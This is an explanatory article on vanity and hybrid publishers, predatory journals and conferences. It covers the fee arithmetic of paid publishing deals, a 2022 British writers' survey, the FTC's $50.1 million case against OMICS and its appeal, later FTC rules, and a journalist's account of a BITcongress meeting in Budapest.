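# Vanity presses, fake book promoters, and predatory journals and conferences in the age of generative AI

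## How businesses earn money from people who want to be published

Vanity presses, predatory journals and predatory conferences earn their money from people who want to publish a book, place a scientific paper or speak at a meeting, whereas ordinary publishers earn theirs from readers. Fake book promoters sell reviews, publicity and book-club appearances to authors whose books are already on sale. The customers may be as different as a retired teacher with a memoir and a hospital doctor who needs one more paper before a promotion committee meets. They are buying a form of public acceptance, and they usually pay before they can tell what it is worth.

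Vanity publishers have existed since the 1800s, according to *IMHO: A Nuanced Look at Hybrid Publishers*, an essay by the American publishing commentator Jane Friedman. One American firm, Vantage Press, opened in 1949 and abruptly disappeared in 2013, according to *Vanity, Subsidy, and Hybrid Publishers* by Writer Beware, an authors' watchdog affiliated with the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. Some of these businesses obey the law and deliver roughly what their contracts promise. Others commit advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays first for a benefit that never comes, or run impersonation scams, in which the scammer poses as a real editor, agent, author, book club or company.

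### How the money normally moves

In trade publishing, the part of the industry that supplies bookshops, the publisher pays the author. It buys the right to sell a manuscript, pays for editing, design, printing and distribution, and gives the author a royalty, which is a share of each sale. Larger houses pay some of the royalty before publication, as an advance. The publisher takes all the financial risk and recovers its spending by selling books and licensing rights. The *Model Trade Book Contract* from the Authors Guild, the main American authors' association, puts the usual royalty on adult trade books at around 10 to 12%, so the author earns about £1 from a £10 paperback.

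Scientists don't expect royalties for their papers. For a long time university libraries supported journals through subscriptions, and many still do. Open-access journals are free to read, so they need another source of income. Many charge a fee for each paper they publish, called an article processing charge, which is paid by the author or the author's university or research funder. Funders don't cover every such charge, and in a table from cOAlition S, an international group of research funders, publishers commit to warning authors when the funder will not pay.

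Charging authors removes a check that trade publishing has built in, though many excellent journals do it. A trade publisher loses its own money when it prints books nobody wants, but a journal that charges per paper earns its fee whether or not anyone reads the result, and it loses income with every rejection. Peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before the journal accepts it, is supposed to be the safeguard. But reviewers mostly work out of sight, so an author whose paper is accepted after four days cannot easily tell whether an expert read it. Outsiders know even less, so they rely on signs such as indexing, the listing of a journal or paper in a database like Scopus, PubMed or Google Scholar.

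A novelist who has read a little about publishing knows that a bill from the publisher is a bad sign. A biologist can't identify a predatory journal this way, because reputable journals often charge fees too.

### Where the dishonest trade shades into the honest one

A vanity press is a publisher that earns its income mainly from its authors' fees rather than from selling books to readers. Almost none call themselves vanity presses. They offer "partnership", "contributory" or "subsidy" publishing, and they can charge authors indirectly. According to Writer Beware's *Seven Prolific Vanity Publishers* (2019), the American firm Morgan James requires authors to commit to buying up to 2,500 copies of their own book at print cost plus $2 each, or as much as $5,000 above the cost of printing. PublishAmerica, now defunct, charged nothing up front and then sold its authors faster processing, proof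 corrections and copies of their own books.

Writer Beware accepts that an honest vanity publisher can be a suitable, if expensive, choice for a family memoir or a collection of recipes. Some publishers, however, are criminal. The owner of Press-Tige Publishing took nearly three-quarters of a million dollars from more than 200 authors, kept offering contracts after the firm had stopped producing books, and was sentenced to five years in federal prison. PageTurner Press, whose call centre pursued older authors, is a recent case of the same kind.

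A hybrid publisher shares costs with the author. Some choose their books carefully and work hard to sell them, but others are vanity presses under a newer name. Publishers Weekly's *Inside Hybrid Publishing* (2026) describes a firm that is open about its fees, Wise Ink in Minneapolis, which evaluates the manuscript and then sends a proposal that prices the editors, the cover designer and the book manager separately. The author pays half before each service and half afterwards. The Independent Book Publishers Association, an American trade body with hybrid publishers among its members, issued nine criteria for genuine hybrid publishers in 2018, but nobody enforces them. Victoria Strauss, who co-founded Writer Beware, told Friedman that so many exploitative firms now call themselves "hybrid" that all a writer can reliably infer from the word is that there will be a fee.

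A predatory journal charges authors while misrepresenting or omitting its peer review, editors, fees or indexing. The Queensland Government's consumer-protection page *Vanity and predatory publishing* describes publishers that hide the processing charge until they have accepted the paper, then send the invoice. The American case against the publisher OMICS concerned this kind of conduct. Predatory journals can be hard to distinguish from weak ones, which may have lazy reviewers but deceive nobody. *Shining the Spotlight* (Nissen, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), an article for people who manage medical publications, reports that even professionals in the field confuse predatory journals with low-ranking ones, and that some questionable publishers own both indexed and unindexed titles. Inclusion in Medline, the curated American index, guarantees less than many researchers suppose. The managing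 editor of one Medline-indexed journal asked an author to stretch a 1,000-word report to 4,000 words because full articles would help the journal's citations. Compilers of warning lists, which name publishers, journals or firms they judge deceptive, also disagree about borderline cases.

Organisers run predatory conferences to collect registration fees. They select talks loosely or not at all, and often make false claims about who is speaking or who is in charge. Respectable scientific meetings also charge their speakers, and many accept most abstracts, so false claims are a better sign that a conference is predatory than fees or easy acceptance.

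### A legal vanity contract in numbers

Austin Macauley, a British company with branches in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, describes its model as hybrid. Writer Beware classes it as a vanity publisher and receives more reports and questions about it than about any other. The company says it considers every manuscript for a traditional deal. When Writer Beware published *Questions for Vanity Publisher Austin Macauley Yield Few Answers* (2016), four authors had reported offers without a fee and more than 60 had reported offers with one. The blog acknowledges that complaints are a skewed sample, but the gap is wide. The fees ranged from £1,275 to £7,700, and the contracts listed them as "Advances" even though the authors had to pay them.

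A typical offer appears in a question from a novelist called Leah, in *Austin Maccauley*, a thread on the Writers & Artists website. The company asked for about £2,500 and offered 25% of the "net sales price" of printed copies and 40% on e-books. A quarter sounds generous beside a trade royalty of 10 to 12%. But the trade percentage usually applies to the cover price, while net means what the publisher receives after the bookseller's discount, and the Authors Guild reckons that at about half the cover price. If the paperback costs £10, the arithmetic goes like this:

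- The publisher receives about £5 per copy.
- The author's 25% of that is £1.25.
- £2,500 divided by £1.25 is 2,000 copies, the number the author must sell to get the fee back.

So the author pays £2,500 for a royalty only a few pence higher than a trade author gets without paying. The print run will probably be far below 2,000. *UK investigation into hybrid publishing finds widespread dissatisfaction* (2022), in the Australian trade publication Books+Publishing, reports that paid-for publishers rarely intend more than an e-book, printing on demand or a very short run. One British writer paid £2,300, possibly to a different company, and received 25 copies, along with posters, postcards, flyers and bookmarks.

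In the same deal, the publisher earns far more from the author's fee than from sales. If the book sells 67 copies, the median in a British survey of such deals, the publisher keeps £3.75 of each £5, or about £250 in all, and has to pay for printing out of that. The fee brought in ten times as much before any copies were sold. The publisher therefore loses almost nothing if the book fails, and any money it spends on marketing reduces a profit it has already made.

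Other contracts offer authors their money back if the book sells enough copies. According to Writer Beware's *Vanity Publisher Alert*, the Austrian firm Novum charged authors from just over $2,000 to more than $8,000. It paid no royalties until 500 copies had sold and offered a full refund after 750. Copies that authors bought themselves did not count towards the refund. Writer Beware suspects that Novum set both thresholds well above what its books usually sell.

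*Vanity Publishing & Austin Macauley* is harshly critical but concedes that none of this is illegal in itself. It comes from Jericho Writers, a British company that sells courses and membership to aspiring authors. Austin Macauley prints the book, puts it on Amazon, makes modest efforts at publicity and lets shops order it, though they have no obligation to stock it. In the versions of the contract that Writer Beware examined, the grant of rights had no stated end and only the company could decide to stop publication, so the author may still be bound long after the book has disappointed.

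Authors sometimes obtain court judgments against publishers they accuse of breaking a contract. Writer Beware relays a Reddit post in which a customer of Olympia Publishers, a British firm with close ties to Austin Macauley, reports suing for breach of contract in small claims court in 2025 and obtaining a judgment for £2,430.50. Olympia had not responded to the claim, so no judge ruled on the merits. The company has since threatened to sue the customer unless the post comes down.

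### The 2022 survey of British writers

The figure of 67 copies comes from *Is It a Steal?*, a report published in April 2022 by two trade unions for writers, the Society of Authors and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain. Between February and April 2021, they surveyed 240 writers about deals in which the writer pays for publication and also gives up rights or a share of the profits. Fees ranged from £330 to more than £10,000, with a median of £2,000. The median royalty income was £68 and the median loss £1,861. Of the writers who had accepted a deal, 59% said their book was not on sale in bookshops, supermarkets or other retailers. Respondents named 91 companies, so the problem is not limited to a few.

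The most widely repeated figure was that 94% of paying writers lost money. It is calculated correctly but rests on only 65 answers. Radius Book Group's *Let's Discuss Hybrid Publishing* (2022), a critique by an American publisher that itself charges authors, reports that 125 writers had accepted a deal, of whom 61 reported a loss and four a profit. The 94% is 61 out of 65, which leaves out the other 60 writers who had accepted. If all 60 had made a profit, which is very hard to believe, 49% of the 125 would still have lost money; if all 60 had lost money, the figure would be 97%.

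The Society of Authors' press release, *Vanity publishing* (2022), was less precise than the report. It stated that most writers "paid over £2,000", which cannot be right if £2,000 is the median, and it called the median loss the "average".

Radius also objects that the 240 writers surveyed were all British and made up only 1.6% of the two unions' combined membership of 14,800. People with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a form, so the true share who lost money may be lower than 94%, but it would have to be far lower to change the advice. Only 36% of the writers were dissatisfied with the deal overall. Many had lost nearly everything they paid and did not much mind, or had never expected it back.

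Hybrid publishers objected to the report, chiefly because it grouped them with vanity presses and called paid-for deals the worst option open to a writer. RedDoor Press' *Hybrid Publishing* (2022) makes this complaint most candidly. RedDoor, a British firm that published 20 to 25 books a year, said that it rejected manuscripts, sold through proper distributors and returned rights on request, and that its authors had just missed out on trade deals. In its model, the author took the risk that trade houses refused, and the firm admitted that some of its authors never broke even. A year earlier, it had offered to help the Society of Authors write a code of practice, but it heard nothing more after one encouraging reply.

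In *We All Need to Be Defended Against Predatory Publishing Practices*, Brooke Warner made a similar case for She Writes Press, the American hybrid that Warner founded in 2012. Warner argued that bad actors, who would ignore any list of recommended principles, had stolen the hybrid label from firms that vet manuscripts and distribute books properly. Warner has heard heads of self-described hybrids say sincerely that they met all but two of the trade association's nine criteria. The Authors Guild's *AG Statement on SOA's Hybrid Publishing Report* sided partly with Warner, calling She Writes Press highly reputable and noting that the British report concentrated on three companies.

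She Writes Press' *FAQs* (2026) prices a package at $12,000, plus printing. When a shop sells a $17.99 paperback, $8.99 comes back; the press takes 40% of that, printing costs $3 to $4, and the author keeps between $2.41 and $3.41. Recovering the $12,000 therefore takes roughly 3,500 to 5,000 shop sales. Friedman, in a comment under Warner's article, cites the conventional wisdom that 98% of books sell no more than 5,000 copies. An author who sells by hand at full price keeps $14 or more per copy and needs to sell fewer than 900, which is one reason hybrid presses suit people who speak at conferences for a living.

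Warner told Friedman in 2022, when the package cost $8,500, that about 10 to 15% of the press's authors earned back all their costs, and that every author hears this figure during onboarding. But in the same essay, Strauss called the press "completely opaque" about how likely its authors are to recoup their investment. Even sales that most trade novelists would envy can bring little profit. Friedman's *She Writes Press Two Author Case Studies* includes the finances of the novelist J.A. Wright, who sold 25,097 copies in all formats, spent $64,005 on Facebook and Amazon advertising, and finished about $6,500 ahead.

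The replies show that some fee-charging publishers select, edit and distribute books in good faith, and the survey cannot distinguish them from the rest. On money, the replies are largely consistent with what the unions say. At one of the most respected hybrid publishers in the United States, at least 85% of authors did not recover their costs. Such a publisher differs from a vanity press mainly in that it turns manuscripts down, makes better-looking books and has a sales force that offers them to shops.

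### Why people pay

Rejection is the most obvious reason writers accept these offers. Jericho Writers guesses that trade publishers take one submission in a thousand, or fewer. A writer who has spent years on a novel and months collecting refusals then gets a letter from a company that admires the book. Writer Beware compared several of Austin Macauley's acceptance letters and found whole passages reused, but each author sees only one letter. Such companies also buy search ads, which reach beginners early and often appear above the listings of real publishers. According to Writer Beware's *Are Writers Uniquely Vulnerable to Scams?*, many of the first-time writers who report a scam had not known there was anything to be wary of.

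Not everyone who pays to be published does so out of ignorance. *Is Hybrid Publishing Ethical?*, an essay on Jane Friedman's site, cites Friedman's remark that most writers want something other than money, such as prestige or visibility, and adds that for many a well-made book is a lifelong dream. Consultants and public speakers may use a book to promote themselves and earn the cost back in fees. Jericho Writers dislikes the term "vanity publishing" because the company has never met a victim whose motive was vanity. It describes a woman dying of cancer who hoped her poems would earn a little money for her son. A publisher had offered to bring them out for £7,000. After taking advice, she instead paid a local printer a modest sum to make copies for everyone who would come to her funeral.

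Researchers are under pressure to publish because universities and hospitals hire and promote partly by counting publications, and funders look at the same lists when they award grants. Nissen and colleagues add that shrinking research budgets make honest work harder to do, and that grant money sometimes depends on a paper appearing quickly, while careful peer review is slow. A journal that promises a decision within a week is selling the speed these researchers need.

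Some researchers knowingly pay to publish in predatory journals because each paper adds a line to their CV, and a committee that counts publications may never look up the journal. Others go further and use paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell places on the author list, sometimes to the highest bidder. Nissen and colleagues describe these customers as willing partners. The people deceived are rival candidates, funders and anyone who later relies on the paper, and they can't complain to the seller.

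All of these businesses depend on the first letter they send. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write fluent letters for almost nothing and tailor each one to its recipient by praising a particular chapter or paper, whereas a mass mailing could change little more than the name.

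## The US case against the publisher OMICS

OMICS, a publisher in Hyderabad, India, was sending researchers invitations in bulk years before large language models could do the job. In August 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued OMICS for deceiving the people who replied. The case gives an unusually full picture of a predatory publisher because OMICS had to hand over internal records and its owner had to testify. The FTC won a $50.1 million judgment under a legal power that the Supreme Court took away two years later.

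In March 2019, Judge Gloria Navarro of the US District Court for the District of Nevada decided *Federal Trade Commission vs. OMICS Group Inc* (2019) without a trial. She gave the FTC summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. The FTC had filed more than 15 statements from victims, an expert's report, staff surveys and OMICS's own admissions. OMICS responded with its lawyers' arguments, general denials from its owner and a statement from one satisfied author. The finding that OMICS deceived people is therefore well supported, but some of the figures are less certain than they look because nobody tested them before a jury.

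### The business

Srinubabu Gedela started offering publishing services in India in 2008. A year later, while studying in the United States, he registered the name OMICS Publishing Group and opened an American bank account, according to the FTC's (2018) motion for judgment. By the time of the suit he solely owned three American companies: OMICS Group and iMedPub, which published journals, and Conference Series, which ran scientific meetings. All three had their main office at the same address in Hyderabad. OMICS claimed to have more than 700 journals and more than 50,000 expert editors and reviewers. Its records listed almost 69,000 published articles. An FTC expert's estimate of false conference advertising covered 1,407 meetings.

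The group also traded as Pulsus, Allied Academies, SciTechnol, EuroSciCon and Trade Sci, so a researcher who ignored mail from OMICS might still answer mail from another of its brands. In June and July 2017, during the suit, Gedela filed papers to dissolve the three American companies. The FTC found that the group kept using them, and that Gedela had set up new companies in the United Kingdom and Singapore, some with nearly the same names.

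### An invitation to the wrong Chapman

In January 2017 the *Journal of Bioequivalence & Bioavailability*, published by OMICS, invited the Australian social scientist Simon Chapman to write a short commentary on making a plant chemical in yeast. Chapman, who described the exchange in The Conversation, replied that he knew nothing about the subject. The managing editor, who signed as John Behannon, kept the offer open, saying that Chapman's name appeared in an article on the topic.

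The topic in the invitation was the exact title of a 2014 paper by Chinese scientists in the journal *PLoS One*. The name Chapman appeared in the paper's reference list, which included a dictionary of chemicals published in 1991 by the London publisher Chapman & Hall. When Chapman pointed out that he was not in the paper, Behannon apologised, saying that it might have been a technical error and that the email was automated.

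Chapman concluded that a program had crawled the paper, picked out surnames and matched them to researchers' addresses, perhaps writing to every researcher called Chapman. OMICS admitted only that the process was automated, so the crawler is an inference, though it explains the mistake well. Chapman also noticed that the editor's name was one letter away from that of John Bohannon, a journalist who had already caught OMICS accepting nonsense, and wondered whether the exchange was somebody's experiment. That possibility is less likely to matter because the FTC's files contain many bulk invitations from OMICS journals.

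This was roughly what automated invitations could do before generative AI. Software could find a name, put it into a template with a topic, and send the email for almost nothing, but it couldn't distinguish a scientist from a publishing house. Researchers whom Chapman knew received dozens of these emails a week, deleted them, and shared the silliest for amusement. Some emails kept coming after Chapman blocked the sender, which suggested that the senders rotated their addresses.

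Sending invitations to researchers in the wrong field may not have lost OMICS much revenue. By Chapman's account, only a tiny fraction of recipients submitted a paper, and these were often people new to research publishing. Experienced researchers put off by an absurd invitation were never going to pay, so OMICS lost revenue only from recipients who might have paid if the invitation had matched their field.

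### What OMICS promised and what the FTC found

Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Judges look at the overall impression, so a correction in small print may not help. A seller must also have evidence for a claim before making it, and this requirement weakened OMICS's defense considerably.

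OMICS told authors that all its articles went through peer review. Authors described having papers accepted within days, with no reviewer comments or none of substance. Two scientists who had agreed to be editors said they never received a manuscript. In 2012 Bohannon, who wrote for *Science* magazine, sent two OMICS journals papers with glaring scientific flaws, and both accepted them. In 2016 a journalist at the *Ottawa Citizen* submitted a paper that mixed passages of Aristotle with unrelated modern words and some invented ones, and an OMICS journal published it unchanged.

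*Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2019), written to defend the judgment on appeal, reports that OMICS could produce records of some form of review for only 49% of its articles. OMICS had no evidence of any review for 166 journals that it advertised as peer-reviewed. The brief states at one point that more than half of the articles received no review at all, but missing records don't prove that, because a publisher might review a paper and lose the paperwork. Still, OMICS had promised to review every article and needed evidence to support that promise.

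Gedela told The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that OMICS journals reviewed their papers to international standards. In a sworn statement to the court, he said that OMICS managed reviews with another company's software, which does not show whether anyone carried them out. On appeal, OMICS argued that proper review need not take weeks or months, and that it was only the publisher and could not be held responsible for hasty reviewers. The FTC replied that OMICS itself had promised the reviews and collected the fees.

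OMICS also failed to substantiate its claim to 50,000 experts. It produced a list of 14,598 names, with evidence that 380 of those people, spread over 130 journals, had agreed to serve. More may have agreed, since many scientists accept such invitations and OMICS may have kept poor records. But some had never agreed, and others had resigned and could not get their names removed. One biochemist had joined an editorial board and later found that OMICS was presenting her as editor-in-chief. OMICS weakened its case further by naming academics who it said supported its journals. The FTC contacted more than 50 of them, and over half of those who replied regretted the connection or would no longer recommend the journals.

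OMICS also advertised high impact factors. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive. Researchers understand the term to mean the figure that Thomson Reuters, and later its successor Clarivate, calculates for the journals it indexes, and hiring committees consult that figure. No OMICS journal had such a figure. OMICS calculated its own ratios from Google Scholar searches, and its websites sometimes called them "unofficial", usually far down the page, and sometimes attributed them to the Thomson Reuters report. OMICS argued that many citation measures exist, which is true, but it offered no evidence that authors understood "impact factor" to mean anything other than the Thomson Reuters figure.

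Its indexing claims were simpler to disprove. OMICS websites carried the logos of PubMed and Medline, databases run by the US National Library of Medicine, and said its journals appeared in them. OMICS admitted that none of its journals was in Medline or PubMed Central, the library's archive of full papers. The library had refused them because of the company's publishing practices and had told it to stop claiming a connection. OMICS was still making the claim in an email nearly a year after a formal demand to stop. Gedela argued in defence that more than 900 respected scientists had recommended the journals for inclusion. On appeal, OMICS argued that it had meant only that its journals were in reputable databases *like* Medline, but the FTC produced a page that listed Medline and PubMed by name.

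An author who tried to check the claim could easily have been misled. American law requires papers from research funded by the National Institutes of Health to be available in PubMed Central, so a search there would have found a few OMICS articles. OMICS also bought some journals that the library already indexed, though the library dropped them once it learned who the new owner was.

OMICS's invitations asked authors to reply with a manuscript and mentioned no charge. Authors learned of the fee when their paper was accepted and the invoice arrived. Five authors in the court papers received bills of between $919 and $2,719, and complaints to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, reported some above $4,000. Authors who tried to withdraw often got no answer, further demands, or a separate fee for withdrawing. One received so many demands that he feared for his credit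 rating. The papers were also hard to publish elsewhere, because journals do not normally accept work that another journal has published. Some authors got their papers back only after threatening legal action. In September 2017 the court ordered OMICS to stop deceiving authors while the case continued, yet some of its emails still left out the fee.

OMICS pointed out that its main website had a page about charges. It also produced a sworn statement from one author, Cindy Orser, that the fee was clear and reasonable, which the judge acknowledged. But an author who replied to an email, or went straight to a journal's submission page, might never see the page about charges. On appeal, OMICS added that researchers should have known to expect a fee when an invitation mentioned "open access". That is its best argument, since many honest open-access journals do charge, but it came too late because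 OMICS had not raised it before Judge Navarro. It also doesn't explain why the invitations left out the amount.

OMICS charged more than $1,000 a head for its conferences and advertised well-known scientists as speakers or organisers. Some delegates paid to attend and found a small gathering without those scientists. Before a 2016 meeting in Philadelphia, one researcher wrote to three of the listed organisers, and none had agreed to attend. The FTC surveyed people named in advertisements for a random sample of 100 conferences, and an agency economist found that 60 of the advertisements named at least one person who had not agreed to the role. OMICS produced no documents to show otherwise, but cited letters of welcome from host cities and said that speakers sometimes cancel.

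### How the court reached $50.1 million

The calculation covered the period from 25 August 2011 to 31 July 2017:

- OMICS took $50,740,100 in publication and conference fees.
- It paid back $609,289 in refunds and chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses.
- The difference is $50,130,811.

OMICS had returned a little over 1% of what it took. The court did not deduct what OMICS spent on salaries, software or venues. Courts in such cases measure what customers lost, and the FTC quoted a judge who had compared a defendant making a similar request to a robber "seeking to deduct the cost of his gun".

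Some customers surely knew what they were buying, but the court could still presume that every customer had relied on the false claims if the FTC showed that the claims were widespread and had harmed real people. The FTC also had to offer a reasonable estimate of the unjust gains. The burden then shifted to OMICS to prove that the estimate was too high, and any doubt caused by its own conduct counted against it.

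OMICS objected that some authors had submitted a second paper and so could not have been confused about the fee. But it named none of these authors and didn't say how many there were, and Orser had published with it only once. The objection was reasonable, since some researchers do pay such journals knowingly, but Judge Navarro added that an author who knew the price could still believe the false claims about editors and indexing. The judgment was against the three companies and against Gedela personally, because he controlled them and had answered complaints about the practices.

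### The appeal and the dissent

On 11 September 2020 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment (*Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc*, 2020). All three judges agreed that OMICS had broken the law and that Gedela was liable, but they split 2–1 over the amount.

Judge Danielle Hunsaker accepted that fraud ran through the whole journal business, so the FTC could count all of that income, but she treated the conferences differently. The FTC had found a false name in 60 of the 100 advertisements it sampled, and its expert estimated the share among 1,407 conferences at between 49.7% and 69.7%, so several hundred meetings may have had honest advertising. Hunsaker compared each conference to a separate product, with its own organisers and speakers, and noted that OMICS had reported conference income separately for 2016 and 2017. She concluded that the FTC could have made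 a better estimate than 100% of conference income, and that the burden should not have passed to OMICS until it did. She would have sent that part of the case back to the lower court.

The majority saw the conferences as parts of one deceptive scheme and found that OMICS had advertised them widely enough for the presumption to cover every delegate. It reasoned that if some of the advertising was honest, OMICS should have shown which.

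The sample supports Hunsaker's point about precision. The true share of false advertisements may be higher than 60%, because the economist didn't count people who could not remember whether they had agreed. But one person listed without agreeing was enough to put a conference among the 60, even if everyone else on the programme turned up. Neither opinion gives the conference income for the whole period, so the size of the possible overcharge is unknown. If conferences had brought in half the money, and 40% of that was honestly earned, the judgment would have been about $10 million too high.

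### What happened after the judgment

The court permanently barred the defendants from misrepresenting their journals and meetings but let OMICS stay in business under certain conditions. The defendants may call a journal peer-reviewed only if outside experts review its papers. They must state all fees clearly before accepting a manuscript and say who calculated any impact factor. They must get written consent from every editor and speaker they name and send the FTC a copy. The order covers any publishing or conference company that Gedela or the other defendants control, and it names several, including Pulsus Group, Allied Academics and Euroscion, so they cannot avoid it by changing a company's name. They must also report changes in their companies to the FTC for 20 years.

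It is unclear how much of the $50.1 million the FTC has collected, or whether deceived authors got their money back. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) generally leaves out what happens in a district court after judgment. The court ordered banks and companies anywhere in the world to surrender the defendants' assets within ten business days of receiving notice. An American judge can enforce that order against an American bank, and Gedela kept the group's revenue in a Citibank account in Palo Alto until at least 2015. But the group's main offices are in Hyderabad, where the order has no direct force.

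The court papers also don't show how much of the group is still trading in 2026. In October 2019, six months after the judgment, the FTC told the appeal court that many of the practices were continuing and that Gedela was still in charge. Inviting papers today would not in itself breach the order. The FTC would have to show that an OMICS imprint had lied again or left out information the court told it to disclose.

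### The Supreme Court removes the power

The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue "a permanent injunction", an order to stop. The section doesn't mention money, but for decades lower courts had reasoned that a judge who could stop a fraud could also make the fraudster repay the victims. The FTC based much of its consumer protection work on that reading.

In April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not monetary awards. The FTC had used the section to win a $1.27 billion judgment against a payday lender. The justices held that the agency must seek money for consumers under the parts of the Act that provide for it, subject to their conditions and time limits.

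The Ninth Circuit ruled against OMICS in September 2020, seven months before the Supreme Court decided the lender's case. The Supreme Court had already agreed to hear that case, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote. But OMICS had challenged the calculation of the amount and not the FTC's power to seek money, so the judges held that it had forfeited that objection. If its lawyers had raised the objection and kept the appeal alive until the Supreme Court ruled, it would probably have eliminated the whole $50.1 million and left only the injunction.

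### What such a suit could win today

The FTC can still obtain an injunction under Section 13(b), often quickly. To recover money, it now relies mainly on Section 19 of the Act. If a company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court for refunds. Otherwise, it must first win an order against the company in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency must generally begin within three years of the conduct, whereas the OMICS judgment counted payments made up to five years before the FTC sued.

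This makes the rules valuable, and the FTC issued two in 2024 that bear on publishing. One, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone to pose as a government body or a business, or to falsely claim its endorsement or an affiliation with it, where that would affect a customer's choice. The other, in force since October, bans fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including those that AI writes for people who do not exist, and bans paying for a review on condition that it is favourable. A company that knowingly breaks either rule also risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation, which goes to the Treasury and not to the victims.

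The rules would cover only part of what OMICS did. The false link with PubMed and Medline fits the impersonation rule best, since the National Library of Medicine is a government body and OMICS used its logos without permission. A claim that Thomson Reuters had calculated the impact factors might fit too. The false use of scientists' names is a harder case, because the 2024 rule protects governments, businesses and their staff but not private individuals as such. The FTC could argue that a false speaker list presents a professor as a university's employee, but a court might not agree. Neither rule covers sham peer review, which is not a consumer review, or a fee first disclosed after acceptance.

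Fake book promoters are more legally exposed than journals. Writing to a novelist while posing as a real publisher violates the impersonation rule, and selling invented reader reviews violates the reviews rule. The reviews rule also applies to buyers, so an author who knowingly pays for fake reviews could be in breach too.

The FTC has begun to use the impersonation rule in court. Its status report lists 2025 suits against sellers of debt relief and of help with tax debts, in which it pleaded the rule alongside others. In the tax case, the State of Nevada joined as a plaintiff and relied on its own consumer laws, which the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect. A publisher could face the same combination of federal and state claims. But the agency has many other cases to handle. In June 2026 the report listed 56 cases seeking injunctions or refunds across the American economy, including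 mergers, and the OMICS case took four years from complaint to appeal ruling.

OMICS is in a worse position than a newcomer because it is already under a court order. A defendant who breaks such an order is in contempt, and courts can still make that defendant compensate the victims. James Noland settled an FTC case in 2002, then ran new multilevel marketing schemes. He and his co-defendants argued that the Supreme Court's ruling barred the court from making them pay. According to GALA's *Ninth Circuit Affirms the FTC's Authority to Seek Damages After AMG Capital*, the appeal judges rejected this argument for both the contempt sanctions and the refunds for a rule violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Gets Pyramid Scheme Operators' $7 Million Sanction Upheld* (2025) puts the sanctions at more than $7.3 million. In May 2026 a court held the payment processor Cardflex in contempt of a 2015 order and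 made it pay $6.5 million.

If the FTC could prove that Gedela's companies had gone back to inventing editors or hiding fees, it could seek compensation for the resulting losses on the same basis, though it would again have to find the money. A new publisher that did the same things without using PubMed's name in its emails would at first face only an order to stop.

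## What happens at a predatory conference

The judges in the OMICS case saw the company's conferences mostly through their advertising. Stan van Pelt, a Dutch journalist and former neuroscientist, visited a meeting run by another company, BITcongress, which is based in the Chinese city of Dalian and appears on several warning lists. The meeting, NeuroTalk, took place over three days in June 2024 at a Radisson hotel in Budapest. Van Pelt could not get press accreditation, so he booked a room in the hotel. He described what delegates got for their money in *Welcome to a fake scientific conference*, for the Nijmegen university magazine Vox, and in *Welcome to our fake conference* (2024), for Groningen's university newspaper.

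### From the invitation to the lecture room

BITcongress recruits by email, in messages that tend to open with "esteemed professor" and praise the recipient's "remarkable research". Van Pelt received one himself. Such emails usually offer the chance to speak. Koçak (2019) reports in *Precise and Immediate Action against Predatory Conferences* that 80% of the conference invitations one junior academic received in a year did so. A BITcongress employee in Budapest confirmed that anyone who accepts and pays the fee may in principle give a talk. Van Pelt later tested this by proposing a lecture on how aliens influence human brain activity for the next NeuroTalk, in Dublin, and the organisers readily accepted it.

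The website listed the Budapest fee as $1,650 to $3,050. Alexander Minnaert, a professor of education at the University of Groningen, had registered for an edition in Singapore. The organisers cancelled it because of the pandemic and would not refund the money, so he went to Budapest instead, at his university's expense. Niels, a postgraduate at Utrecht University, paid more than €1,000 of his own money after the organisers pressed him to register quickly for a discount. He looked them up only after paying, and found the warnings. When he tried to cancel, he got back only part of the fee.

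The programme listed speakers but gave no summaries of their talks, which delegates normally use to decide what to hear. It also named Marije Wijnberge, a trainee anaesthetist in Amsterdam, who had never agreed to speak and recalled at most asking for more information. Van Pelt believes that BITcongress deliberately lists anyone who replies, in order to attract their colleagues. Her case alone doesn't prove this, though OMICS did much the same. Behrooz Alizadeh, an epidemiologist from Groningen, came partly because the organisers had promised him a place in the keynote session, which they then withdrew.

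In a session on fundamental research in neuroscience, one speaker discussed mobile internet on trains and buses, and the next discussed osteoporosis in dental procedures. Many speakers were near or past retirement, and many talks covered studies at least five years old. BITcongress was running eight other conferences in the hotel at the same time, on subjects from cardiology to smart materials, and none of the delegates van Pelt interviewed knew about them. The staff put total attendance at about 400. The "Annual World Congress of Digestive Disease" consisted of two sessions.

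Still, the scientists were real, the event ran smoothly, and lunch and drinks were free. Minnaert refused to call the meeting a scam because he had made new contacts and enjoyed hearing about medicine. Marisol Hernández of the University of Chile, who had spent thousands of euros to attend, felt cheated. Ciska Heida, a Parkinson's researcher at the University of Twente, had liked the idea of a broad programme because the better-known conferences keep inviting the same people. She would have stayed at home if she had known what it was like. Nobody van Pelt spoke to planned to attend again. BITcongress replied to van Pelt's criticism that it had invited nearly 100 Nobel laureates over ten years, that its costs were high and that its speakers were very happy.

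### Where the money comes from

Van Pelt estimates that registration fees brought in close to a million euros. At the advertised prices, 400 delegates would pay between $660,000 and $1.22 million, so his estimate holds if nearly everyone paid. The true figure was probably lower, since BITcongress had paid for Alizadeh's registration and hotel room. For Dublin, it offered van Pelt a place at half price, $750, and then asked, "How much can you afford?" If every delegate in Budapest had paid $750, fees would have totaled $300,000. The hotel would not say what it charged, so the profit is unknown.

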